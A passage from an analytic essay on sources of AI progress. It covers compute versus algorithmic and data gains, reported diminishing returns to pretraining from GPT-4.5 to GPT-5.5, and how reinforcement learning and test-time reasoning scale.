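To find out how much compute raises ability, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a family share methods and data but differ in compute. Ability rose by 0.168 points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). Among leading models, the ability that compute couldn't explain rose by 0.297 points a year. To gain that much from compute alone, a developer would need

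*e*^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

times as much each year. The weak point is the 0.168, which is an average over three families of only four models each. Two of the families imply a gain of 4 or 5 times a year and the third implies 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50.

The total ability of leading models rose by about 0.55 points a year, so by this estimate roughly half the improvement came from better methods and data. That share is higher than Ho and colleagues' earlier range of 5–40%, but the two studies measure different things over different years.

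*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each of several test scores, it fits a line through the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model. From 2023 to 2025, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold a year on a weighted average. Such lines are fitted to only a handful of models, and extrapolating from so few can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would give a 244-million-fold gain (5¹²) in a year.

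A co-author of the 2024 study reviews this work in a 2026 newsletter article for Epoch AI. His best guess is a gain of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though he says this guess could easily change. He is more confident that the gain is at least several times a year, partly because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU with about the same training compute. That comparison suggests a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

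| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | Loss on standard texts, 2012–2023 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 | Scores on 38 tests |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200, for the coming year | Catching up with existing models |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 | Best guess, all training |

The ranges overlap so much that the table doesn't show whether progress has sped up. The higher figures come from test scores and include some post-training, while the lowest comes from pretraining loss alone.

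### Better data

If methods improved tenfold each year, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would have brought almost a millionfold gain. Epoch AI's author finds this hard to believe because the two designs are so similar. Both are transformers, though DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts and newer kinds of attention.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that a great deal of the progress people attribute to algorithms came from better training data. From his experience in the field, he lists only a few recent algorithmic changes that mattered much, chiefly reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and an extra training stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. He notes that both depend heavily on the data. He thinks better data has had far more effect than smaller changes such as improved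 mixtures of experts.

Developers can improve training data in several ways. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, but developers now filter pages from the whole web, often with a classifier trained to predict which pages will be useful for training. They also pay experts to write examples. Surge AI, a company that supplies such data, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2024. Other methods include synthetic data, which other models generate, and distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one.

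*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Steven Byrnes, puts rough numbers on one case. A small model called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the saving of about 600 times could consist of

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (faster code) × 8 (better data)

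Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend. The 8 is a guess chosen to give the right product, so the example shows that data could matter this much but is weak evidence that it did. Byrnes also estimates that, apart from the transformer and the tuning of its settings, better learning algorithms have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on Patel's website, describes a direct comparison that combines old and new models with old and new data. The models go from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the data from a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens to a much larger and more carefully filtered one from 2025. Data made the bigger difference, but the article warns against concluding that work on the models was much less important.

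However, Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering training data helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If that holds for other kinds of text and filters, some of the data gains measured in small models won't carry over to the largest ones. Better data is also a poor explanation for the estimate of 3 times a year, because training on educational web pages may help a model answer science questions without making it much better at predicting the next word in Wikipedia. Better data is more likely to explain the higher estimates, which use test scores.

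Distillation saves compute only if somebody has already trained a larger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of a larger model, BERT, and took only 3% as much compute to train. That is a gain of over 30 times if we count only DistilBERT's training, but training both models took 103% of BERT's compute. Distillation lets other developers catch up with less compute, which helps to explain MIRI's high figures, but it doesn't by itself produce a model better than the best existing one.

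So if Millidge is right, some of the credit given to human ingenuity belongs to compute. Expert-written examples are the sort of labour Brooks wanted to count, but synthetic data takes compute to generate, and studies that count only the final training run leave that compute out.

### Why there is no fixed split

The effects of compute and better methods multiply, so the percentage of progress credited to compute depends on which you count first and on how you measure progress.

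Suppose that compute grows 100-fold and better methods make each unit of compute 10 times as effective, so effective compute rises from 1 to 1,000. If you count the growth in compute first, it raises effective compute from 1 to 100, and the methods add the remaining 900. If you count the methods first, they raise it from 1 to 10, and the growth in compute adds 990. The methods therefore get about 90% of the credit for the same growth if they are counted second, and about 1% if they are counted first.

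Measuring the loss instead gives different percentages. If the removable loss starts at 1 and is inversely proportional to effective compute raised to the power 0.1, it ends at 0.50.

| Measure of progress | Methods' share if compute comes first | Methods' share if methods come first |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | 90% | 1% |
| Removable loss | 26% | 41% |
| Logarithm of effective compute | 33% | 33% |

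Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, a technique from game theory, to average each factor's contribution over all the orders in which the factors could be counted. This convention is fair, but the result still depends on the measure and on which models they compare. In the first version of their paper, methods account for about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, and 5% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-2.

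Logarithms make the order irrelevant, as the last row shows, but only if the gain from better methods is the same at every scale. Suppose better methods multiply effective compute by 10 at the original budget and by 100 at the larger one, so that effective compute ends at 10,000. Counting the methods first gives them a factor of 10 and compute a factor of 1,000. Counting compute first gives each a factor of 100. On a logarithmic scale, the methods' share is therefore 25% if they are counted first and 50% if they are counted second. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, grows with scale. At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues found less than a 100-fold gain from all the methods they considered, but they estimated a gain of about 3,360-fold at 2023 budgets.

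*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) describes the same problem as a choice between two measures. One is how much more compute 2020 methods would need to match a 2024 model, and the other is how much less compute 2024 methods would need to match a 2020 model. If the gain from better methods grows with scale, the first number is larger.

For some other programs, researchers can test both new software on old hardware and old software on new hardware. Ho and colleagues describe such a test of SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Solvers from 2019 running on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware, so it's reasonable to give hardware and software equal credit in this case. The matching experiment for language models would require training an LSTM,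 an older type of model, on a modern budget, which would be expensive and produce a model with little practical use.

People also disagree about what counts as a method. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that better methods and more efficient use of hardware together gave about a 4-fold gain each year. Byrnes suspects that part of this gain is also counted as growth in compute. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, and the larger system runs at only 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%, which makes the system 1.5 times as productive. But if someone had already counted the new chips at 60%, the compute figure already includes that gain.

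### Whether better methods need compute

Even an exact split between compute and methods would describe only the final training runs. Moravec argued in 1976 that faster computers help people find better programs by letting them try more. If so, some of the progress attributed to methods came from the compute that researchers used to find them. A commenter on *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an online forum post, takes an extreme version of this view, writing that "'algorithmic' is just 'compute' in a trenchcoat" and that progress in methods will stop once progress in compute does.

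Experiments probably need to be large as well as numerous. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Other ideas, like the transformer, help mainly at larger scales. An Epoch AI writer gives the example of training a model to reason, which would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that experimental compute is the only input to better methods. From this and the steady growth in the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, they infer that methods improve about 3.5-fold a year. In their model, if compute grows half as fast, so does the logarithm of task length. But this result follows from their assumption, which they admit is contestable, so it isn't evidence that researchers are replaceable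 or that compute is irreplaceable.

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to test the assumption in another 2025 paper, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They asked whether hiring more researchers could make up for a shortage of research compute. In their basic model it could. But in a second version, where useful experiments have to grow with the largest AI models, extra researchers were of little use without extra compute. Data from four companies over ten years can't settle which version is right, so the conclusion depends mostly on whether one believes that experiments must be near full size.

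The disagreement matters most if AI systems take over the research, since a company could then add researchers much faster than chips. Economists model this with a number *r*, where doubling all the research done so far multiplies the efficiency of the methods by 2^*r*. If *r* is 1.2, doubling the research makes methods 2.3 times as efficient, so the same chips can do more than twice the work and progress speeds up. If *r* is 0.8, methods become only 1.7 times as efficient and progress slows down. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Many of them assume that methods become 3 times as efficient each year, and assuming 10 times instead would about double *r*.

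But the Epoch AI author thinks these estimates also count gains from scaling up a few old ideas as researchers' contributions. He expects the shortage of compute to strongly limit progress, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain from software in a single year at about 15%. Forethought is less sure what the evidence implies. If the best methods of the past worked only because compute grew, progress on a fixed supply of chips should be slower than the historical rate. But each new level of compute may also make new methods possible, and nobody knows how many remain to be found at the current level.

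Better data is the most likely way around the limit. Better practice problems for reinforcement learning might improve a model without a larger training run. An Epoch AI article notes that models had recently improved a lot without much growth in training compute, and its author thinks better data explains this more easily than methods that help only at larger scales. Testing whether new problems help also takes compute, but perhaps much less than finding another advance like the transformer.

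## Reports of diminishing returns to pretraining

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the largest pretraining runs were improving models less than AI companies had hoped. Since GPT-3, steady gains from larger pretraining runs had been the best evidence for the hardware-first view, so a real end to those steady gains would be strong evidence against it.

### What people reported in late 2024

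The main example was OpenAI's next large model, codenamed Orion. It improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 and wasn't consistently better at programming, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, which summarises an article in The Information. NDTV's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, a Bloomberg story, added that Google's next Gemini model was below internal expectations, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus did better than its predecessor but not by as much as it should have given its size and cost. These accounts came from unnamed sources, and the companies published no measurements confirming them.

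Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the AlexNet paper and co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*). In a conference talk that December, he described a limit that developers would eventually meet, saying that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end". His reason, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, was that compute keeps growing but "we have but one internet". A press report reposted by Low (2024) adds that he thought existing data could still take AI further.

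### Four meanings of diminishing returns

People used the phrase for at least four different things:

1. The scaling law's built-in cost. Each further gain of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last one, even when the law holds perfectly.
2. A break in the law. A large model does worse than a formula fitted to smaller models predicts.
3. A shortage of text. The formula may be right, but developers can't find the amount of text it assumes.
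4. A better return elsewhere. Pretraining works as well as before, but the same money buys more improvement in another stage of development.

Pretraining would have stopped working as expected only if the scaling law had broken down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic accepted this possibility in a podcast that Bloomberg quoted. He called scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing but was not certain.

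The report about Claude 3.5 Opus comes closest to describing a break, but it doesn't specify whether Anthropic's expectations came from a scaling law or from what customers would pay for. Two of Bloomberg's sources also gave some support to the claim of a text shortage, blaming Orion's weak programming partly on too little code to train on.

### GPT-4.5 and the scaling law

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. According to Lockwood's *GPT-4.5*, the model also cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o, which most customers were using, for each token it read and 10 times as much for each token it wrote.

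The scaling law did not predict a large improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 used about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining compute, about ten times as much as GPT-4, while GPT-4 had used about 65 times as much as GPT-3. We can roughly estimate the expected improvements from the corrected Chinchilla values if we assume 20 tokens per parameter for the two newer models and no change in methods.

| Model | Training compute | Predicted removable loss | Fall from the previous model |
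|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.19 | – |
| GPT-4 | About 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The formula therefore predicts that the step to GPT-4.5 would be about a quarter as large as the step to GPT-4. The exact numbers are unreliable because OpenAI kept both designs secret, but they show that the diminishing returns built into the law would produce a much smaller improvement than last time.

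In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow compared GPT-4.5 with a trend based on eight Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months. Methods can't have changed much in that time, so differences between the models mostly reflect compute. tmychow used the same relationship between compute and scores to extrapolate from GPT-4, and found that GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend.

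This is the best public evidence against a break, although it isn't conclusive. It uses test scores, and OpenAI had two years to improve its methods between the two models. Those improvements could have hidden a weaker return on compute. A published loss curve for GPT-4.5 would be much better evidence.

### GPT-5 and the cheaper alternative

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks and probably took less compute to train. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before.

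Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI could get more from spending on later training than on pretraining. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. Then new ways of training models to reason made the later stage far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could now get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million, which cuts total spending about ninefold. Epoch AI warns that the figures are rough and that the saving varies between tests.

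OpenAI could in principle have trained GPT-4.5 the same way. But this kind of training requires many experiments and carefully made practice problems, and both take longer with a bigger model. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, so it worked with a smaller model.

OpenAI also didn't have enough chips. Another hundredfold increase in compute would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and a run of that size would have occupied at least 200,000 of them for months. The company also needed chips for its customers and its experiments. Since OpenAI lacked the chips for such a run, the fact that it didn't do one isn't evidence that the returns would have been poor.

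The saving couldn't last long, because it depended on the later stage, reasoning training, being tiny. Epoch AI cites an estimate that puts the growth of compute for reasoning training at tenfold every four months. At that rate, $2 million would become $200 million in eight months, and a developer would then have to increase its whole budget to keep scaling. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, made the same argument when he wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" but was waiting for the returns from reasoning to fall to a similar level.

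GPT-5 is therefore good evidence that compute brought a better return outside pretraining, but not that the pretraining trend had broken. It is also weaker evidence against the importance of compute than it seems, because Epoch AI counted only the final training run. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute, including experiments, in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, so the total compute behind GPT-5 was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

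### How much text is left

The Digital Insider's *OpenAI faces diminishing returns with latest AI model* cites a June 2024 forecast that developers will use up public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, who made the forecast, estimate the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, allowing for differences in quality and some repetition.

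At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run with GPT-4.5's compute budget would need about 26 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of that stock. At the same ratio, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a run of nearly 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, over 100 times larger than GPT-4.5's. On these figures, the world wasn't short of text in 2024, though developers may well have been short of good text on particular subjects, as Bloomberg's sources said about code.

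However, the leading designs now use text faster. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters process each token, so the same compute can process more tokens. A comment on the forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead* suggests that a very sparse model might do best with about 240 tokens per active parameter. If so, 300 trillion tokens would support a training run of only about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the shortage could arrive within a few years. Another forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, forecasts that a 2028 model will need 4 times as much text as is available, and a 2031 model 15 times as much.

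Repetition can fill the smaller of these gaps but not the larger. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* fitted a formula for what repeated text is worth. If a developer has *U* tokens of different text and repeats all of it *R* times after the first pass, the result is about as good as having

*U* × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − *e*^(−*R* ÷ 15.4))]

tokens of new text. Four passes (*R* = 3) are worth 3.7 times the original text, but fifteen are worth only about 10 times, and even endless repetition would never be worth more than about 16.

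Developers can also have models write new training text, with mixed results. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when each model is trained only on the previous one's output, quality degrades over the generations and rare cases disappear first. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that adding the generated text to the original human text, instead of replacing it, could prevent this. In 2025 Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2, tested the more modest step of rewording existing text. A model trained ten times on the same encyclopaedia text answered about 24% of a set of factual questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten reworded versions answered about 29%.

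Rewording text helps a model learn the facts in it but adds no new ones. Lila Tretikov, an investor and former Microsoft executive, told Bloomberg that companies can generate plenty of text but struggle to make it varied and good without human guidance.

Other kinds of data may help. According to gdymind's notes from a question session with Google's Gemini team in late 2025, one team member doubted that data was running out and said that Gemini had trained on only part of the available video. Nobody has shown how many tokens of text a year of video can replace in training, so it's hard to know how far the unused video would move the limit.

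### Sutskever and LeCun on what scale leaves out

Sutskever developed his view in a November 2025 interview with Patel. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". A year earlier he had told Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling, so the dates are loose. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He thought the basic problem was that models generalise much worse than people. Evolution, he thought, could explain why people learn to see and move so easily, but not why they learn mathematics and programming from so few examples, since our ancestors did no mathematics or programming.

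Headlines made this sound like a claim that progress would stop. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that Sutskever corrected them within days. He expected current methods to keep bringing improvements but thought "something important" would still be missing. This view is compatible with an unbroken scaling law, so better test scores can't refute it.

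Sutskever's second argument bears more directly on hardware. He said that people in the 1990s had good ideas but could only demonstrate them at a very small scale, which convinced nobody, so compute was the bottleneck. Now, he said, there is enough compute to test most ideas. No experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 chips from 2017, which he estimates are equivalent to about two of today's. Patel objected that the transformer won acceptance only after people had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. His company has much less compute than its largest competitors, so he has a reason to hope that small experiments are enough.

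Yann LeCun rejects language models altogether as a route to human-level intelligence, calling them "not a viable path" (*For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, Alliancy, September 2026). He has long argued that text carries too little information about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes in 16,000 waking hours, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model. He wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions.

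LeCun's argument is about the kind of data, so it would stand even if the internet were ten times larger and the scaling law held forever. It is easier to defend for robots than as a claim that models trained mainly on text can't reason about things they haven't seen, because such models now solve research problems in mathematics. Marcus, who had been predicting since 2018 that progress would hit a wall, welcomed the reports of a slowdown, but neither Sutskever nor LeCun concluded that the missing part was symbolic.

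### Larger runs return

The companies soon reported new gains from pretraining. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, attributed the model's improvement to better pretraining and later training, and wrote that there were "no walls in sight". Sutskever acknowledged in the interview with Patel that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining.

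OpenAI followed in April 2026 with GPT-5.5. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* describes it as a fresh start after more than a year of building on older models. In Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that the new base contained perhaps two years of research. In its September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the new model partly to large investments in pretraining. Brockman called its training run OpenAI's first on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*.

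These companies are raising enormous sums to buy chips, so they have a strong incentive to report that bigger runs still produce better models. Outsiders can't check, because the training compute of the closed frontier models of 2026 isn't public and can't be calculated from the number of chips alone. If 100,000 chips each sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 116 days, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how long the run lasted or how it divided the time between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

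The same problem affects Claude Mythos Preview, whose abilities were far ahead of those of earlier models. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed from Anthropic's overall supply of chips that the company had used about 10²⁷ FLOP. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that this would be roughly on the long-term trend, but its author found no reliable estimates for recent models. Estimates for older closed models aren't much better. Epoch AI partly inferred the training compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its test scores, so using that figure to show that compute improves test scores would be circular.

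We can measure the overall pace of progress with more confidence. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, using the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues. The scores below come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Date | Index | Points a year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
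| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, even as the press was reporting a slowdown. The index doesn't show what caused this, since it combines gains from pretraining, reasoning training and better methods. The result rules out a general stall, but pretraining could still have stalled for a year while other gains made up the difference.

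### Consequences for the three claims

These reports barely weaken the necessity claim. GPT-5 matched and surpassed GPT-4.5 with less training compute, which is a reason not to name any exact amount of compute as the minimum for a given ability. But developers needed huge computers for both models, and Sutskever's account of the 1990s supports the practical version of the claim, that good ideas could not be shown to work until computers were powerful enough.

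The episode was a useful test of the sufficiency claim. If progress had depended on pretraining alone, its rising cost should have slowed the whole field until somebody made a discovery. Instead, companies already had another productive use for their compute when the first reports appeared, as one would expect from Moravec's picture of experiment and occasional insight. The episode doesn't show whether this will continue all the way to human level. If Sutskever is right about generalisation, more compute won't be enough without an idea that nobody has published.

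This evidence weakens the dating claim most. Epoch AI noted that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs in the field were growing about fivefold a year. A forecaster who knew the size of each year's largest run would have been wrong about which models were best and why they improved. Chip prices also can't predict when training will run out of text, which could happen anywhere between 2 × 10²⁷ and 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, depending on a design choice. The index has risen more regularly than the compute in any single training run, so measured ability is a better basis for extrapolation, though there is no agreed score for human-level AI.

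## Reasoning models and computing power spent at the time of use

While the press debated pretraining, developers were putting more compute into reinforcement learning and into answering each question once a model was trained. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that both raised the scores of OpenAI's new model, o1, but the company kept its method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek explained how it had trained a similar model.

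### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. The simpler one, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, began as a language model fresh from pretraining. DeepSeek told it to write out its reasoning between two markers and then give an answer, but showed it no examples of good reasoning. Each training step had four parts:

1. The model wrote 16 different answers to each of 32 questions, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic.
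2. A program scored each answer. In mathematics it compared the result with the known one, and in programming it ran the code on test cases. Using the markers properly earned a separate reward with equal weight.
3. The training algorithm compared each answer's reward with the average for the same question.
4. It changed the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

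The size of the change depended on the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the reward depends only on correctness, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.9, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of getting it right at least once in 16, so the method needs a pretrained model that already succeeds sometimes.

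DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the best American high-school students, the model's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had not directly rewarded these changes. Accuracy and length both jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length. The training took about 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of the compute for pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

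### Ways to spend compute on a question

The simplest way to spend more computing power at the time of use is to have the model reason for longer. A model does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token, so one that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers does about 1,000 times as much as one that writes ten. The model can also build on its earlier steps.

Another way is to ask the model the same question many times and take the most common answer. This raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME score to 86.7%. A vote among 64 answers raised o1's score from 74% to 83%. Voting works when the model's wrong answers differ from one another. If a model is right 40% of the time, the right answer will nearly always win the vote if the mistakes all differ, but it will usually lose if the model gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model without this training, improved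 only from 9% to 13% with 64 votes.

A checker can do better than a vote, because the right answer needs to appear only once if the checker can recognise it. OpenAI reached 93% on the AIME by generating 1,000 answers to each problem and ranking them with a learned scoring function. It also entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. The model scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem, chosen partly by testing the programs. Choosing at random would have averaged 156. The same model scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal, when OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, so that the contest's own grader could identify the best programs.

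Checkers can also score each step of a solution, so that a search can abandon a bad line of reasoning early, much as a chess program abandons a bad line of play. But a learned checker makes mistakes, and a search that tries many answers tends to find wrong ones that the checker scores highly. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found that choosing the best-scoring of several answers was enough to exploit a checker trained on another model's work. They also trained a model to revise its own answers, but about 38% of its correct answers became wrong at the next revision, so they still needed a vote or a checker to choose among the revisions.

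### Trading model size for thinking time

Snell and colleagues then asked whether extra computing power at the time of use could replace a larger model. On competition mathematics problems, they compared one of Google's PaLM 2 models with a model about 14 times larger that answered straight away. Both had the same total amount of computing power for pretraining and use.

Suppose the larger model has *M* times as many parameters, both models pretrain on *D* tokens, and the larger one will generate *U* tokens for its users. Training costs 6 FLOP per parameter per token and use costs 2, so the smaller model can spend

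*M* + 3 × (*D* ÷ *U*) × (*M* − 1)

times as much inference-time compute as it would by answering straight away. With *M* = 14, this is about 258 times if *U* is 0.16 of *D*, but only 16 times if *U* is 22 times *D*. The saving from training a small model pays for a lot of thinking only if people don't use the model much.

When the models were used lightly, the smaller one did better on easy and medium questions. The larger one did better on the hardest questions, where extra thinking barely helped, and it often did better when the models were used heavily. Snell and colleagues also found that choosing the method by a question's difficulty could take a quarter of the compute and still match the usual approach of picking the best of many answers. But they estimated each question's difficulty from 2,048 sample answers and didn't count the compute that took.

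*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on a set of 500 mathematics problems. The best way to use the compute again depended on the model, the checker and the difficulty of the problem.

These results, like GPT-5's success with less training compute, are evidence against tying the necessity claim to an exact minimum amount of compute. They also fit McCarthy's distinction between speed and knowledge. Extra time helps a model that already has roughly the right methods, but does little for one that lacks them.

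### How reinforcement learning scales

In OpenAI's charts for o1, accuracy on the AIME rises in nearly a straight line each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor, both for reinforcement learning and for thinking time. The charts cover only about a hundredfold range. Khatri and colleagues provided a more detailed public test, using over 400,000 chip-hours in total. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured how often it solved 1,000 others that they had held back. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

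*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*H* ÷ *C*)ᴮ)

*R* is the success rate after training compute *C*, *R*₀ is the rate at the start and *A* is the ceiling. *H* is the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. In one set of experiments, *B* was about 2 for the best recipe. When *B* is 2, three times *H* gives 90% of the possible gain and ten times *H* gives 99%.

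A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of the study's largest run closely predicted the result at 100,000. This makes reinforcement learning predictable in the way that pretraining already was, but with a ceiling well below a perfect score, at about 61% for the best recipe on the small model. In an early test, calculating the network's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, so part of an apparent limit can come from an engineering detail.

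Longer reasoning and a larger model also raised the ceiling. The larger model passed the small model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that looked better on small budgets fell behind on large ones, and they connect this with the bitter lesson. Each ceiling applies to one model and one set of problems. A company that reaches it can't get much further by running the same training for longer, and needs a better model, better methods or new problems.

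### Ord's estimate of the cost

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord read the slopes off OpenAI's charts. A hundredfold increase in thinking time took o1 from about 20% to 80% on the AIME, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning took it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's later chart for o3 shows a similar slope.

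As with GPT-5's training, developers could afford these increases only because the starting amounts were so small. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord thought that xAI's Grok 4 had reached this point and that its competitors were close. He roughly estimated that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before developers had to rely on longer thinking, which they pay for with every question.

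In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI replies that Ord's slopes rest on very few data points and that better methods can change them. The recipe from Khatri and colleagues had more than twice the slope of DeepSeek's method, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. Epoch AI also points out that the cost of a given ability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI roughly estimates that, overall, such costs fall five- to tenfold each year.

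Ord's figure of 10,000 is therefore weak, but his argument about the small starting point doesn't depend on it. Falling prices are more helpful to people who want last year's abilities than to a developer trying to produce new ones. Progress in 2026 doesn't refute Ord, since he allowed for another jump or two.

### Search and learning with a head start

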